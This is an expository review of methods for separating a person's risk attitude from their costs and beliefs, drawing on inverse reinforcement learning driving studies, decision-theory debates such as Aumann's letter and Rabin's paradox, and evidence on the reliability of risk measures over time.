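When the learner doesn't know the costs, Singh and colleagues write them as a weighted sum of known features, such as following the car ahead too closely or changing speed abruptly. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Fixing the sum doesn't limit which choices the model can explain, because multiplying all costs by the same positive number doesn't change any choice made under a coherent risk measure.

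The conditions for an action to be optimal now contain products of a probability and a weight, so they are no longer linear. The remedy is to treat each product as an unknown in its own right. Suppose the driver considers a braking probability of 0.3 and gives closeness a weight of 0.8 and abruptness 0.2:

| | Closeness | Abruptness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
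| It doesn't brake | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

The learner cuts down the set of possible tables the same way it cut down the envelope. It then reads the probabilities from the row totals and the weights from the column totals.

Not every table comes from multiplying probabilities by weights. Replacing the four products with 0.30, 0, 0.50 and 0.20 leaves all the totals the same, but abruptness would then matter only when the car ahead doesn't brake. The linear program can't exclude such tables. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest checking that the corners of the remaining set all give similar weights and that each corner is close to a true product. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations and three features, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

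The method can separate the driver's cost function from her risk attitude because it assumes that the weights are the same whatever the car ahead does, and that the researchers know the shape of each feature. The second assumption is more worrying. If a driver's discomfort rises more steeply at short distances than the closeness feature allows, the learner can account for her extra caution only by assigning a higher probability to the car ahead braking. It would then misclassify her dislike of being close as risk aversion.

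### Ten drivers and an erratic car

In the driving study, the car ahead chose a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds. It carried on, accelerated or braked with probability 0.3 each, and changed lanes with probability 0.1. The ten drivers knew the possible manoeuvres and knew that their own driving did not affect the choice, but the researchers did not tell them the probabilities. Each person had a minute to get used to the simulator, then drove for about a minute to provide training data for the model and about another minute to provide test data. All the drivers faced the same sequence of manoeuvres.

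The exact method of cutting down the envelope doesn't work here, because a plan covering several seconds includes what the driver would do after each possible manoeuvre, and Singh and colleagues saw only her reaction to the one that happened. They therefore searched for the envelope and cost weights that made her driving most probable under the Boltzmann rule. The envelope was a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. The model driver looked two manoeuvres ahead, choosing first among 15 typical sequences of steering and pedal movements from the person's own driving, then among five coarser ones. This makes the computation manageable but loses the guarantees of the exact method.

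They compared the model with a risk-neutral one that used the true probabilities and also fitted the cost weights. Three drivers show the range of results:

- One stayed about six car lengths behind. Her envelope put the probability of braking between about 0.5 and 0.85, when the true value was 0.3. The risk-sensitive model reduced errors in predicting her distance from the car ahead by 22%.
- Another braked early in many places. The envelope gave braking a very low probability but a wide range for acceleration, and prediction errors fell by 13–14%.
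- A third stayed about three car lengths behind and had an envelope with no clear bias. The two models did about equally well, with a 2.6% improvement for distance and a 0.3% deterioration for relative speed.

Across all ten drivers, the median improvement in predicting distance was about 10%. For the most cautious driver, the improvement was clearest when the cars were close. At one such moment, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model predicted that she would move closer. When the cars were far apart, the risk-sensitive model sometimes did worse because it predicted that she would brake earlier than she did. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible after a minute of training.

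Ignoring risk attitude can distort the inferred costs in either direction. For the driver who braked early, the fitted weight on closeness was 0.19 in the risk-neutral model and 0.07 in the risk-sensitive model, because the risk-neutral model could represent her caution only as a dislike of being close. For the most cautious driver, the risk-neutral weight was lower, at 0.05 compared with 0.09.

The study is good evidence that the extra flexibility improves predictions, but weaker evidence that the envelopes measure attitudes to risk. A driver who thinks braking very unlikely has little reason to brake early, so the second envelope is hard to take literally. The risk-sensitive model also reduced errors in sideways position by 12% for the driver who appeared risk neutral, even though most of the danger came from speeding up and slowing down, so some of the improvement may have had nothing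 to do with risk. Nobody had told the drivers the probabilities, so an upper limit of 0.85 on braking could reflect a mistaken belief as easily as a cautious attitude.

### Learning costs from reactions and risk from preparation

Once the car ahead has braked, the driver no longer has to guess what it will do. If her reactions then involve no uncertainty, they depend on her costs but not on her attitude to risk. The room she leaves beforehand depends on both. A learner can therefore estimate her costs from her reactions first, then use them to infer her risk envelope from her preparations.

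*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies this two-stage approach to driving. Its advantage over fitting everything at once is that a driver's caution before the event can't change the estimate of her costs. But it assumes that her costs stay the same before and after the event, and that she reacts well once it has happened. If she panics when the car ahead brakes, her reaction will be a poor guide to what she was trying to avoid. Chen and colleagues also have to predict how the driver would have reacted to manoeuvres that didn't happen, and they warn that the results depend heavily on the quality of the cost estimates.

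Their main contribution is a way to choose informative situations. If a robot controls the car ahead, it can pick the manoeuvre likely to reveal most about the person driving behind. Many demonstrations reveal nothing new because their cuts remove only distributions that earlier cuts already removed. The direction of a cut depends on the costs of the person's action under each event. For each manoeuvre, the robot computes the cut directions for many actions the person might take next. It then favours manoeuvres whose cuts would point in directions it hasn't yet explored, while keeping some chance of choosing others.

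Chen and colleagues tested this on six simulated systems and people, with known costs and three possible events. Over 30 runs of 100 steps for each system, predictions improved faster and varied less between runs than with manoeuvres drawn from a fixed distribution.

The test with human drivers was much weaker. Participants changed their driving style from one session to the next, so the researchers did not compare sessions with and without active choice. Instead, they examined one session in which the car ahead had drawn its manoeuvres from a fixed distribution. In their example, most of the information about a risk-seeking driver came from one moment, when she kept up her speed for about four seconds while rapidly approaching the car ahead. At that point, the active method would have only slightly favoured acceleration (probability 0.42) over steady speed (0.38).

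Active choice could also change the attitude it is meant to measure. If the car ahead brakes often because braking is informative, the person behind will come to expect it and leave more room. Chen and colleagues assume the envelope stays fixed, but acknowledge that people adapt to what they observe.

### Designing environments that tell explanations apart

A learner with full control over the probabilities can use the interactive method in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* even when the costs are unknown. Each candidate explanation on the learner's list then has its own cost function, risk measure and, for tasks with many steps, discount factor.

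Suppose the list contains two explanations of why someone takes 40 dollars over an even chance of 100. On one, she values money in proportion to its amount but judges each option by the average of its worst 80% of outcomes. On the other, she is risk neutral and values 40 dollars at 52% of 100. On a scale where 100 dollars is worth 100, the two explanations give these values:

| Option | Worst 80% of outcomes | Risk neutral |
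|---|---|---|
| 40 dollars for sure | 40 | 52 |
| 52% chance of 100 dollars, otherwise nothing | 40 | 52 |
| 50% chance of 100 dollars, otherwise 40 | 62.5 | 76 |
| 73% chance of 100 dollars, otherwise nothing | 66.25 | 73 |

In both cases she finds a sure $40 as good as a 52% chance of $100, so asking only about the sure $40 can't distinguish the explanations. Her choice between the last two options can, because she takes the 73% chance if she judges options by their worst outcomes and the chance of $100 or $40 if she is risk neutral.

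One-step choices can separate risk attitude from reward here because the risk measure changes the weight of probabilities, while the reward changes only the value of outcomes. If her risk aversion came from a curved utility function, these choices could not separate it from reward. Someone with linear reward and a utility of 52 for 40 dollars would make the same choices as the risk-neutral person in the table.

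Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal prove that any two different candidate combinations of costs and risk attitude lead to different choices in some environment. Their proof requires at least three outcomes with different costs, because with only a good and a bad outcome, everyone picks the option with the smaller chance of the bad one, whatever their costs or risk attitude. They also assume that the person always chooses optimally, and that in long tasks the learner sees the person's whole policy.

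To keep track of the candidates, the learner calculates regret, which is how much worse the person's choice would be than the best option if a given candidate were correct. After several choices,

probability of a candidate ∝ exp(−k × total regret)

where k controls how quickly the learner draws conclusions. Suppose the two explanations begin equally likely and she takes the 73% chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, her regret is zero under the worst-outcomes explanation and 0.03 under the risk-neutral one. With k = 4, the value in the main simulations, the probability of the worst-outcomes explanation rises only from 50% to 53%. She would have to give about 25 such answers for it to reach 95%. A larger k is faster, but it can make the learner settle on the wrong candidate.

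The learner also uses regret to design the next environment. It takes the two most probable candidates and calculates how much each would regret choosing the other's best option. It then looks for the environment that maximizes the product of these two regrets. For the options in the table, the regrets are 3.75 and 3, so the product is 11.25. Raising the 73% chance to 75% would make the choice clearer for someone who judges by the worst outcomes but leave a risk-neutral person nearly indifferent, and the product would fall to 6.25. Another version of the rule averages over all pairs of candidates, which helps early on, when the true explanation may not be among the top two.

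In simulations with 36 candidates and 500 environments to choose from, both versions identified the correct candidate much faster than choosing environments at random, which took up to 5,000 rounds. Learning was slower in long tasks, where the discount factor was also unknown. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal prove that if the costs are known, a single choice can distinguish any number of candidate risk measures, provided it offers one option for each candidate. Distinguishing 36 candidates this way would mean showing someone 36 lotteries over as many as 73 outcomes, which nobody could compare reliably.

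They also tested what happens when the true attitude is missing from the list. With designed environments, the learner eventually settled on the closest candidate, while with random ones it never clearly decided. A close approximation is useful, but the candidates' probabilities alone don't show that every candidate is wrong. The learner should also check the total regret of the candidate it settles on. If the person chooses optimally, the correct candidate has no regret, so a total that keeps growing means that the list is incomplete or that she makes mistakes. The simulations involved no human participants, and a real learner could rarely set the environment's probabilities freely. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal give the example of cars, which have to obey the laws of physics.

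### Deciding part of the answer in advance

In a game, the uncertainty comes from what the other player will do. In the model Tian and colleagues use, a level-1 player expects the other to yield, and a level-2 player expects the other to behave like a level-1 player. Players also weight probabilities as in prospect theory. The learner tries to infer the players' rewards, probability weighting and levels of reasoning from their moves.

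The simulated players crossed a small room to different doors without bumping into each other. Probability weighting made level-1 players more careful, because they underestimated the chance that the other player would yield, and level-2 players bolder, because they overestimated it. A player's caution is therefore weak evidence of her probability weighting unless her expectations of others are also known.

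From 100 simulated pairs of paths, the learner identified the two players' levels of reasoning correctly 86% and 92% of the time. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a standard method. But the standard method modelled neither risk nor levels of reasoning, and it treated the other player's path as known in advance, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from modelling risk.

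Tian and colleagues separate reward from risk attitude partly by learning only some of the risk parameters. The learner estimates 25 reward values for each player and the probability weighting, but they fix the exponent of the value function at its true value of 0.7. All rewards are gains, so loss aversion plays no role. If the exponent were also unknown, the learner could probably reproduce some of its effect by changing the 25 rewards. The test shows that the method can recover probability weighting when the rest of the risk attitude is known, but it would not be known for a real person.

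Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and choose the whole risk measure before learning begins. They infer a distribution of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number, which suits tasks in which the same action sometimes earns a high reward and sometimes doesn't. The learner looks for reward distributions under which the demonstrator's returns have first-order stochastic dominance over those of its own policy, meaning that the demonstrator is no more likely than the learner to fall below any given return. It also trains its own policy to do well on the chosen risk measure, usually the average of the worst 5% of returns.

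In one test, a simulated risk-averse agent could walk to either of two goals, one with a reliable reward and one with a variable reward. It chose the reliable goal in nine out of ten demonstrations. The method correctly inferred that both goals had high average rewards and that one was variable. However, a risk-neutral agent that valued the variable goal slightly less could have produced the same ten paths. The method reached the right answer because the researchers had built in the assumption of risk aversion.

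Fixing the risk measure is reasonable when the aim is to imitate. On a simulated running robot with occasional heavy penalties for speed, the learned policy scored 3,469, close to the expert's 3,540 and well above the 2,828 from copying the expert's actions. Wu and colleagues report that the choice of risk measure matters little, provided it isn't too far from the expert's. They do not claim to recover a unique reward, and they leave learning the risk measure to future work.

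Their study of mice suggests that measuring reward independently could also help separate it from risk. They inferred rewards from 159 sequences of spontaneous behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, and compared them with recordings of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals in the brain. The correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine was about 0.3. That is too weak for dopamine to stand in for reward, but even a noisy signal can favour one of two explanations that predict the same behaviour but different rewards.

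## Separating risk attitude from beliefs about probabilities

Suppose a person can choose between 40 dollars for sure and a bet that pays 100 dollars if her last train home doesn't run, and she takes the 40. Nobody has told her how reliable the train is. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she must think the chance of a cancellation is below 40%. But she may think it is 50% and be risk averse. Under power utility with exponent a, she then prefers the 40 dollars whenever 0.4ᵃ is above 0.5, which means a is below about 0.76. Even a belief of 70% fits her choice if a is below about 0.39.

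A lottery with stated probabilities helps separate her risk attitude from her beliefs. If she finds 40 dollars exactly as good as a 55% chance of 100 dollars, her exponent is about 0.65. Given that exponent, if she would exchange the bet for 19 dollars, she must think the chance of a cancellation is about one third, since 0.19 to the power 0.65 is about 0.34.

We can also measure her beliefs without estimating her utility function. We offer her a choice between the bet and a lottery that pays the same 100 dollars with a stated probability, and vary that probability until she is indifferent. The probability at which she is indifferent is called her matching probability. Because both options have the same prizes, the curvature of her utility doesn't affect the result. Probability weighting doesn't affect it either if she distorts stated and unstated probabilities in the same way.

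We can infer very little from a refused bet if its odds aren't stated. Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, shows that Rabin's argument from small bets to large ones depends on knowing that the chance is even. Suppose we know only that a risk-averse person refuses a bet on some event in which she would either lose 100 dollars or win 105. We can then infer only that she refuses bets on the same event that risk at least 100 dollars and offer no better ratio of gain to loss. She might still accept a bet to lose 200 or win 220, or even one to lose 50 or win 52.

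### When the value of money depends on the event

The matching probability equals her belief only if 100 dollars is worth the same to her whether or not the train runs. That is doubtful, because she needs a taxi if the train is cancelled. Suppose she thinks the chance of a cancellation is 20%, but each dollar is worth twice as much to her if it happens. On a scale where a dollar is worth 1 when the train runs, the bet is worth 0.2 × 2 × 100 = 40. A stated chance r of 100 dollars is worth r × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) × 100 = 120r, so her matching probability is one third. She would give the same answer if she thought the chance of a cancellation was one third and valued money the same either way.

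More bets would not help. If x is what she receives when the train doesn't run and y is what she receives when it does, she maximises

p·u₁(x) + (1 − p)·u₂(y)

where p is her belief and u₁ and u₂ are her utility functions in the two cases. We can change p to any other value between 0 and 1 and rescale u₁ and u₂ to compensate, and every choice stays the same. Lotteries with known odds that take place after the event don't remove the problem. They reveal the shape of each utility function but not the relative size of the two. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* sets out the standard framework for such mixed bets, in which the utility function can differ from one state to another.

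Savage's theory of subjective expected utility has two axioms aimed at this problem. The first requires a person to rank outcomes the same way whichever event occurs. The second requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events she would rather bet on. Both are conditions on choices, so we can test them. But the woman who values money double after a cancellation passes both tests, because she chooses exactly like someone with a different belief and a single utility function. To infer a unique belief, we must also assume that utility is the same in every event, and no choice can test that. Tsakas (2023) also argues that bets identify beliefs only under this assumption.

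The economist Robert Aumann raised the objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, published as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In his example, a man's beloved wife faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. Given a choice between 100 dollars if she lives and 100 dollars if a coin lands heads, he may well choose the bet on his wife, since money would mean little to him without her. An observer would conclude from this choice that he thinks her chances are better than even. Savage replied that the difficulty was serious and that he would live with it until something better came along.

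Several kinds of further data can help. Jacques Drèze, in the chapter that included the letter as an appendix, looked at people who can influence the event. The effort someone makes to change the odds shows how much she cares which event happens, which bets with fixed odds don't reveal. But someone who has bet that her house won't burn down may take more care with candles, so her probability of a fire varies with the bet. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, counts this dependence on the chosen act as a second reason why standard theories fail to measure subjective probability. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, disputes the common view that the problem is solvable only when the person can influence the event.

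Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 to ask what a person would choose if the events had particular probabilities. Given her actual beliefs, the woman with the train would give up 50 cents if the train runs to gain a dollar if it doesn't. Asked to suppose that the chance of a cancellation is 50%, she would give up two dollars for the same gain. Because the supposed odds are even, dividing the first amount by the second gives her real odds of a cancellation, which are 0.5/2, or one to four, a belief of 20%. The method's weakness is that she has to answer as if she believed something she doesn't, and nobody can pay her for the answer. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices.

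Tsakas suggests adding a proxy, another uncertain event that the person has no stake in once she knows whether the original event happened. The proxy might be disruption on a railway line she never uses. Bets that count only if her own train is cancelled, or only if it runs, reveal how likely she thinks the disruption is in each case. Suppose she thinks it is 80% likely if her train is cancelled and 30% likely if it runs, and she accepts a published figure of 40% for disruption overall. If p is her probability that her train is cancelled, then 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.4, so p is 20%. The method works only if the proxy is related to the event and doesn't matter to her otherwise.

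### Identified in principle, imprecise in practice

Even if utility is the same in every event, beliefs and utilities can be hard to separate. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) simulates people who choose among options with three possible outcomes. The worst outcome has utility 0, the best has utility 1, and the utility of the middle one is unknown. Each person judges the probabilities from an option's features and chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

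Beliefs and utilities affect these choices only through expected utility, so different combinations of the two can explain the same choices. For example, if the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, an option has an expected utility of 0.5 when the person gives the middle outcome a utility of 0.5 and a probability of 40%, and the best outcome a probability of 30%. The expected utility is also 0.5 if the middle outcome has a utility of 0.75 and the same probability, and the best outcome has a probability of 20%. In the simulations, uncertain choices left both beliefs and utilities poorly determined.

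Helzner proves that lotteries with known probabilities identify the utilities if the lotteries are varied enough. To see how much these lotteries help in practice, he used 100 simulated datasets to compare 50 uncertain choices with a mixture of 25 uncertain choices and 25 choices between known lotteries. The mixture narrowed the credible intervals for the utilities (the ranges likely to contain the true values) by only about 0.8%, and the estimates were no more accurate.

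The main reason is probably noise. The typical simulated person had a β of 1, so she would pick the worst outcome over the best 27% of the time. The best question for estimating a middle utility near 0.5 offers the middle outcome for sure against an even chance of the best and the worst. After 25 answers to that question, the standard error would still be 0.4 at β = 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 at β = 10. Identification means that enough answers would determine the unknowns, but the number needed depends on how consistent the person is and how well the analyst chooses the questions.

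The 0.8% is therefore a poor estimate of what a careful questionnaire could achieve. Helzner did not choose the lotteries to be informative, and he suggests the question above as a possible improvement. He also assumed that people choose equally consistently whether or not they know the odds, and the lotteries with known odds replaced choices with unknown odds instead of adding to them.

Knowing the utilities also doesn't guarantee that we can recover the beliefs. Each option's expected utility is one number, while a belief about three outcomes has two unknowns. In the simulations, the belief model had ten unknowns and the options provided up to 14 independent comparisons, which is enough in principle. When Helzner applied the method to choices by language models, there were at least 64 unknowns and only 29 comparisons, so no amount of data with those options could have determined the beliefs.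 Bets that pay one prize or nothing avoid this problem because each involves only one unknown probability.

### Finding out what a person believes

The simplest remedy is to state the probabilities, as most of the lottery questions in the earlier sections do. This works only if people believe the numbers. Whitmeyer asks why people's decisions should follow the odds they are given, even in a laboratory. A die that people can see and roll themselves is more convincing than a percentage on a screen.

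An analyst can measure utility from bets on events whose probabilities he doesn't know. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* bases such a method on the condition that an amount halfway in value between two others in bets on one event must also be halfway in bets on another. Something in the model is wrong if the halfway points differ. Even if they agree, money may still be worth twice as much to the person after one of the events, such as a cancellation, because doubling the value of every amount doesn't move the halfway point.

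Another remedy is to ask people what they believe. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues for this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness. But a proposer with 100 dollars who cares only about her own payoff would also offer half if she thought the percentage chance of acceptance equaled the number of dollars she offered. An offer of c would earn her (100 − c) × c/100 dollars on average, which is highest at c = 50. Manski considers six combinations of preferences and expectations, and four of them lead to an equal split.

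Survey evidence on asking people for probabilities is encouraging, although economists long distrusted such questions. Manski reports that people are as willing to give a percentage as to answer traditional attitude questions. They use the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%, or to the nearest 1% close to either end. Verbal answers are less useful because phrases such as "fairly likely" mean different things to different people.

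A reported belief also helps with the taxi problem. If the woman says 20% and her matching probability is one third, the corresponding odds are one to four and one to two. The second odds are twice the first, which suggests that money is worth twice as much to her after a cancellation. Rounding makes this estimate imprecise, since the factor would be 2.3 if her true belief were 18% and 1.8 if it were 22%. Paying her for accuracy could bring back the original problem, because a payment that depends on whether the train runs is itself a bet on the train.

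A researcher can instead let people learn the odds before recording their choices. Many economists assume that people already know the odds, an assumption called rational expectations. Manski finds this implausible in most settings, because people trying to learn the odds face the same difficulties as researchers. If labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, teenagers deciding whether to stay in school are unlikely to know. Practice makes the assumption more reasonable for common events in a controlled setting, but a short session isn't enough. The drivers in Singh and colleagues' simulator saw about 40 manoeuvres in one minute, so even a driver who remembered all of them would estimate the 30% chance of braking with a standard error of 7 percentage points. An event with a 1% chance has a 50% chance of never occurring in 69 tries.

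The most ambitious approach is to infer beliefs and preferences together from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, counts 321 unknowns in a problem with 10 states and three actions, made up of the rewards, the beliefs about what each action leads to and the discount factor. A complete policy provides only 20 independent numbers, so the researcher has to make assumptions to determine the rest.

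One option is to study people whose rewards are known. The review describes work on professional tennis players, who are assumed to get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of their beliefs, their choices of where to serve reveal how likely they think each serve is to win. Because a game has only two outcomes, risk attitudes don't affect these choices, so tennis is useful for studying beliefs but poorly suited to studying risk attitudes. The researchers concluded that the players' mistakes came from distorted beliefs. A method that assumed rational expectations would have had to explain those mistakes in some other way.

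An, Hu and Xiao (2018) go further and give conditions under which choices over time identify both expectations and preferences without assuming rational expectations. They apply the method to American women's decisions about whether to work. Cognitive scientists have built related models, in which an observer infers another person's goals and possibly false beliefs from her actions. Many recent inverse reinforcement learning methods instead learn directly from recorded transitions between states, without a separate model of the probabilities. The review points out that these methods thereby assume rational expectations. A driver's mistaken beliefs then distort the estimates of her reward and risk attitude.

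### Ambiguity aversion

A person may also refuse the bet on the train because she dislikes not knowing the odds, as most people did with Ellsberg's unknown urn. A model that assumes expected utility has no term for this dislike. Helzner notes that such a model can represent an ambiguity-averse person as someone with pessimistic beliefs, and has to treat whatever doesn't fit as noise.

To detect ambiguity aversion, we need to ask about both sides of the same event. Suppose the woman's matching probability for a cancellation is 33%. We then find her matching probability for a bet that pays 100 dollars if the train does run, and ask her to report her belief:

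| Explanation | Match for "doesn't run" | Match for "runs" | Reported belief in a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the chance of a cancellation is 33% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| She thinks it is 20%, and money is worth double after a cancellation | 33% | 67% | 20% |
| She thinks it is between 33% and 45%, and judges each bet by its worst case | 33% | 55% | 33–45% |

With a single belief, the two matching probabilities add up to 100%, even if money is worth more in one event than in the other. In the last row they add up to only 88%, because each bet has its own worst case. Fitting an expected-utility model would probably give a belief near 39% and leave the shortfall unexplained. One pair of answers isn't proof, since noise can also move the total away from 100%. The last column requires a question that people can answer with a range, which Manski recommends for those who are unsure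 of the odds.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) look for ambiguity aversion in investment choices. In the experiment they analyse, 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each paying out in one of three states. The participants knew that the second state had a one-third chance, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two.

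Suppose there are three securities, one for each state, and their prices rise from state 1 to state 3. A person who buys more of the second security than of either other one must think state 1 is less than one-third likely, or she would buy more of the cheaper first security. The experimenter then swaps the prices of the first and third securities. If she still buys the second security most, she must also think state 3 is less than one-third likely. No single belief explains her choices, because the probabilities of states 1 and 3 add up to two thirds and so can't both be less than one third.

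Dembo and colleagues scored how closely each person's choices fit various theories, where a score of 0.9 corresponds to wasting 10% of the budget. Only 29% of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities. This rose to 50% when each person was scored on whichever of two other models fit them better. The first model allows ambiguity aversion, and the second keeps equal probabilities but drops the other requirements of expected utility. The first fit better for 43% of people and the second for 45%. Ambiguity aversion was mild on average, but because people were so evenly split, a system can't assume that a particular user is or isn't ambiguity averse.

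## Testing whether a learned risk attitude carries over to new situations

A system that acts for someone will mostly face choices it never asked her about. Suppose a program fits a utility function to forty lottery choices over sums of up to 100 dollars, and its user later asks it to manage her savings. The stakes are larger, months have passed, and nobody can state the odds. Any one of these changes could make the model wrong, so it is best to test them separately, starting with choices close to the original questions.

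### Unseen lotteries

The easiest test is to hold back some of the person's answers, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the ones held back. The model should at least beat a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value. The person's consistency limits how accurate the model can be. If she gives the same answer to a repeated question 80% of the time, and is equally reliable on every question, she picks the option she prefers 89% of the time, so even a perfect model would get 11% of her answers wrong.

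A model that predicts the answers it was fitted to much better than new ones probably has too many parameters for the data. If a model fails only on one kind of lottery, such as small chances of large prizes, it probably lacks a component such as probability weighting. The held-back set should therefore include kinds of lottery that the model wasn't fitted to.

A small average error can mislead. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 360 people in the United States to choose between pairs of lotteries, and fitted two theories to the share of people who chose each option. A theory based on regret had a mean squared error of only 0.01, but its predictions correlated at −0.24 with the actual shares. The shares must have varied so little between questions that even a bad theory could come close to them.

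### The same person later

The 1,507 people in Pedroni and colleagues' study also answered questionnaires about their willingness to take risks and about real activities such as smoking and gambling. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared all 39 measures, which 109 people repeated six months later. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.46 for lotteries and other behavioural tasks, 0.68 for stated willingness and 0.65 for real activities. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.8 as a benchmark for a reliable measure.

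Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found less support for behavioural tasks in a much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. Their estimates of reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 for stated willingness and 0.60 for real activities, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

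A reliability of 0.25 means that a system should give one person's result little weight. Suppose people on average value an even chance of 100 dollars at 36 dollars, and one woman values it at 20 dollars. The best guess at her usual answer is a quarter of the way from 36 to 20, which is 32 dollars. With a reliability of 0.61, the best guess would be about 26 dollars.

To distinguish noise from a real change in attitude, the analyst can repeat the questions after a few days and again after a year. If the person's answers disagree after a few days, noise is the likely cause. If they agree after a few days but not after a year, the person's attitude has probably changed, and the system needs to keep asking. Bagaïni and colleagues found that correlations between repeated measurements fell less with time for behavioural tasks than for questionnaires, which suggests that the instability of the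 task results is mostly noise.

When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, that score was not much more stable than the scores from the separate tasks. If errors were independent, they would average out, and twelve tasks with a reliability of 0.25 would together reach 0.8. People's errors on different tasks may have a common cause, such as the strategy they happened to use that day.

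### Other stakes

Rabin's argument about small and large bets is a reason to include loss aversion in the model, and also a reason to be cautious about extrapolation. In his best-known example, a person refuses an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110, however rich she is. If she maximises expected utility and her utility curve never gets steeper, she must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars, however much she could win.

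To see why, let one unit be the value to her of the last 100 dollars she owns. She refuses the bet, so the next 110 dollars are worth at most one unit. If she already had those 110 dollars, she would refuse the bet again, so the 110 dollars after that are worth at most as much as the 100 dollars just below them. Those 100 dollars are the least valuable part of the previous 110, so they are worth at most 10/11 of a unit. Each further 110 dollars is worth at most 10/11 of the 110 before, so a prize of any size is worth at most

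1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units

For losses, the same reasoning shows that each 100 dollars is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the 100 dollars two steps above it. Losing 1,000 dollars therefore costs her at least

2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2 units

and no prize can make up for that.

Some replies question the premise that she refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth. Gelman (2005) points out that this is the key assumption. But limiting the range doesn't help much. If she has 290,000 dollars and would refuse the bet at any wealth below 300,000, she must also refuse an even chance of losing 2,000 dollars or winning 12 million. Many people also seem to satisfy the premise. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Cox and colleagues in which most of the 41 German students preferred a sure sum to an even chance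 of 110 euros more or 100 euros less, for sums from 3,000 to 110,000 euros.

Others accept the premise but reject expected utility. If a person with linear utility gives an even chance a weight below 10/21, or about 0.48, they will refuse the small bet but not necessarily every large one. This is plausible, since the median weight in Tversky and Kahneman's study was 0.42. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested it with 77 students in Rotterdam, 88% of whom refused an even chance of winning 11 euros or losing 10. After the researchers measured how each student weighted gains and losses and adjusted the odds to cancel the effect, 87% still refused.

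Bleichrodt and colleagues next changed only the reference point. In one version, students received 11 euros and could then gamble on winning 11 more or losing 10. In the other, they received 1 euro and chose between a sure 10 euros and a gamble on 21 euros or nothing. The final amounts were the same, but 78% chose the safe option when the gamble involved a loss, compared with 62% when it didn't. This is good evidence that reference points matter. But most students chose the safe option even when they couldn't lose money, so loss aversion probably isn't the only reason people refuse such gambles, although Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that it is the only cause of Rabin's paradox.

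A closely related reply is narrow framing, or judging a bet on its own instead of together with one's wealth and other bets. In 1963 Paul Samuelson discussed someone who refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. A hundred such bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of an overall loss. A person may well refuse one bet but accept a hundred, so a model fitted to single bets should also be tested on bundles.

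These replies affect what we can infer about large bets from a small one. Suppose a person is indifferent to a bet with an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110. An exponential utility function of wealth fits that answer and implies that she would refuse any even bet that risks more than about 763 dollars, however much she could win. A linear utility function that weights losses 1.1 times as much as gains fits equally well, but implies that she would risk 1,000 dollars for an even chance of winning anything over 1,100. Holt and Laury's finding that people become more cautious as real stakes rise suggests that the loss-averse model overstates her willingness to take large bets. The only way to find out is to ask her about a 1,000-dollar bet, so a system shouldn't rely on a fitted curve far beyond the largest stakes in its data.

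### Other kinds of outcome and real behaviour

Someone who is cautious with money may still ride a motorcycle. Frey and colleagues looked for a general tendency to take risks, similar to general intelligence, that would explain why some people score high on many measures of risk-taking. They found one that was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months. But it accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the 39 measures, and for almost none in the lottery and other behavioural tasks. There were separate factors for health, finance, recreation, traffic, work and choices between lotteries.

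Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between different measures of risk taking. Measures of stated willingness to take risks correlated best with one another, at 0.41, compared with 0.20 for behavioural tasks. Correlations between a task and a questionnaire were around 0.1 or less. Noise doesn't seem to be the main reason these correlations are low, since differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in them. Whether two measures concerned the same part of life explained much more. A system that has learned its user's attitude to financial risk should therefore ask her again before taking risks with her health or time.

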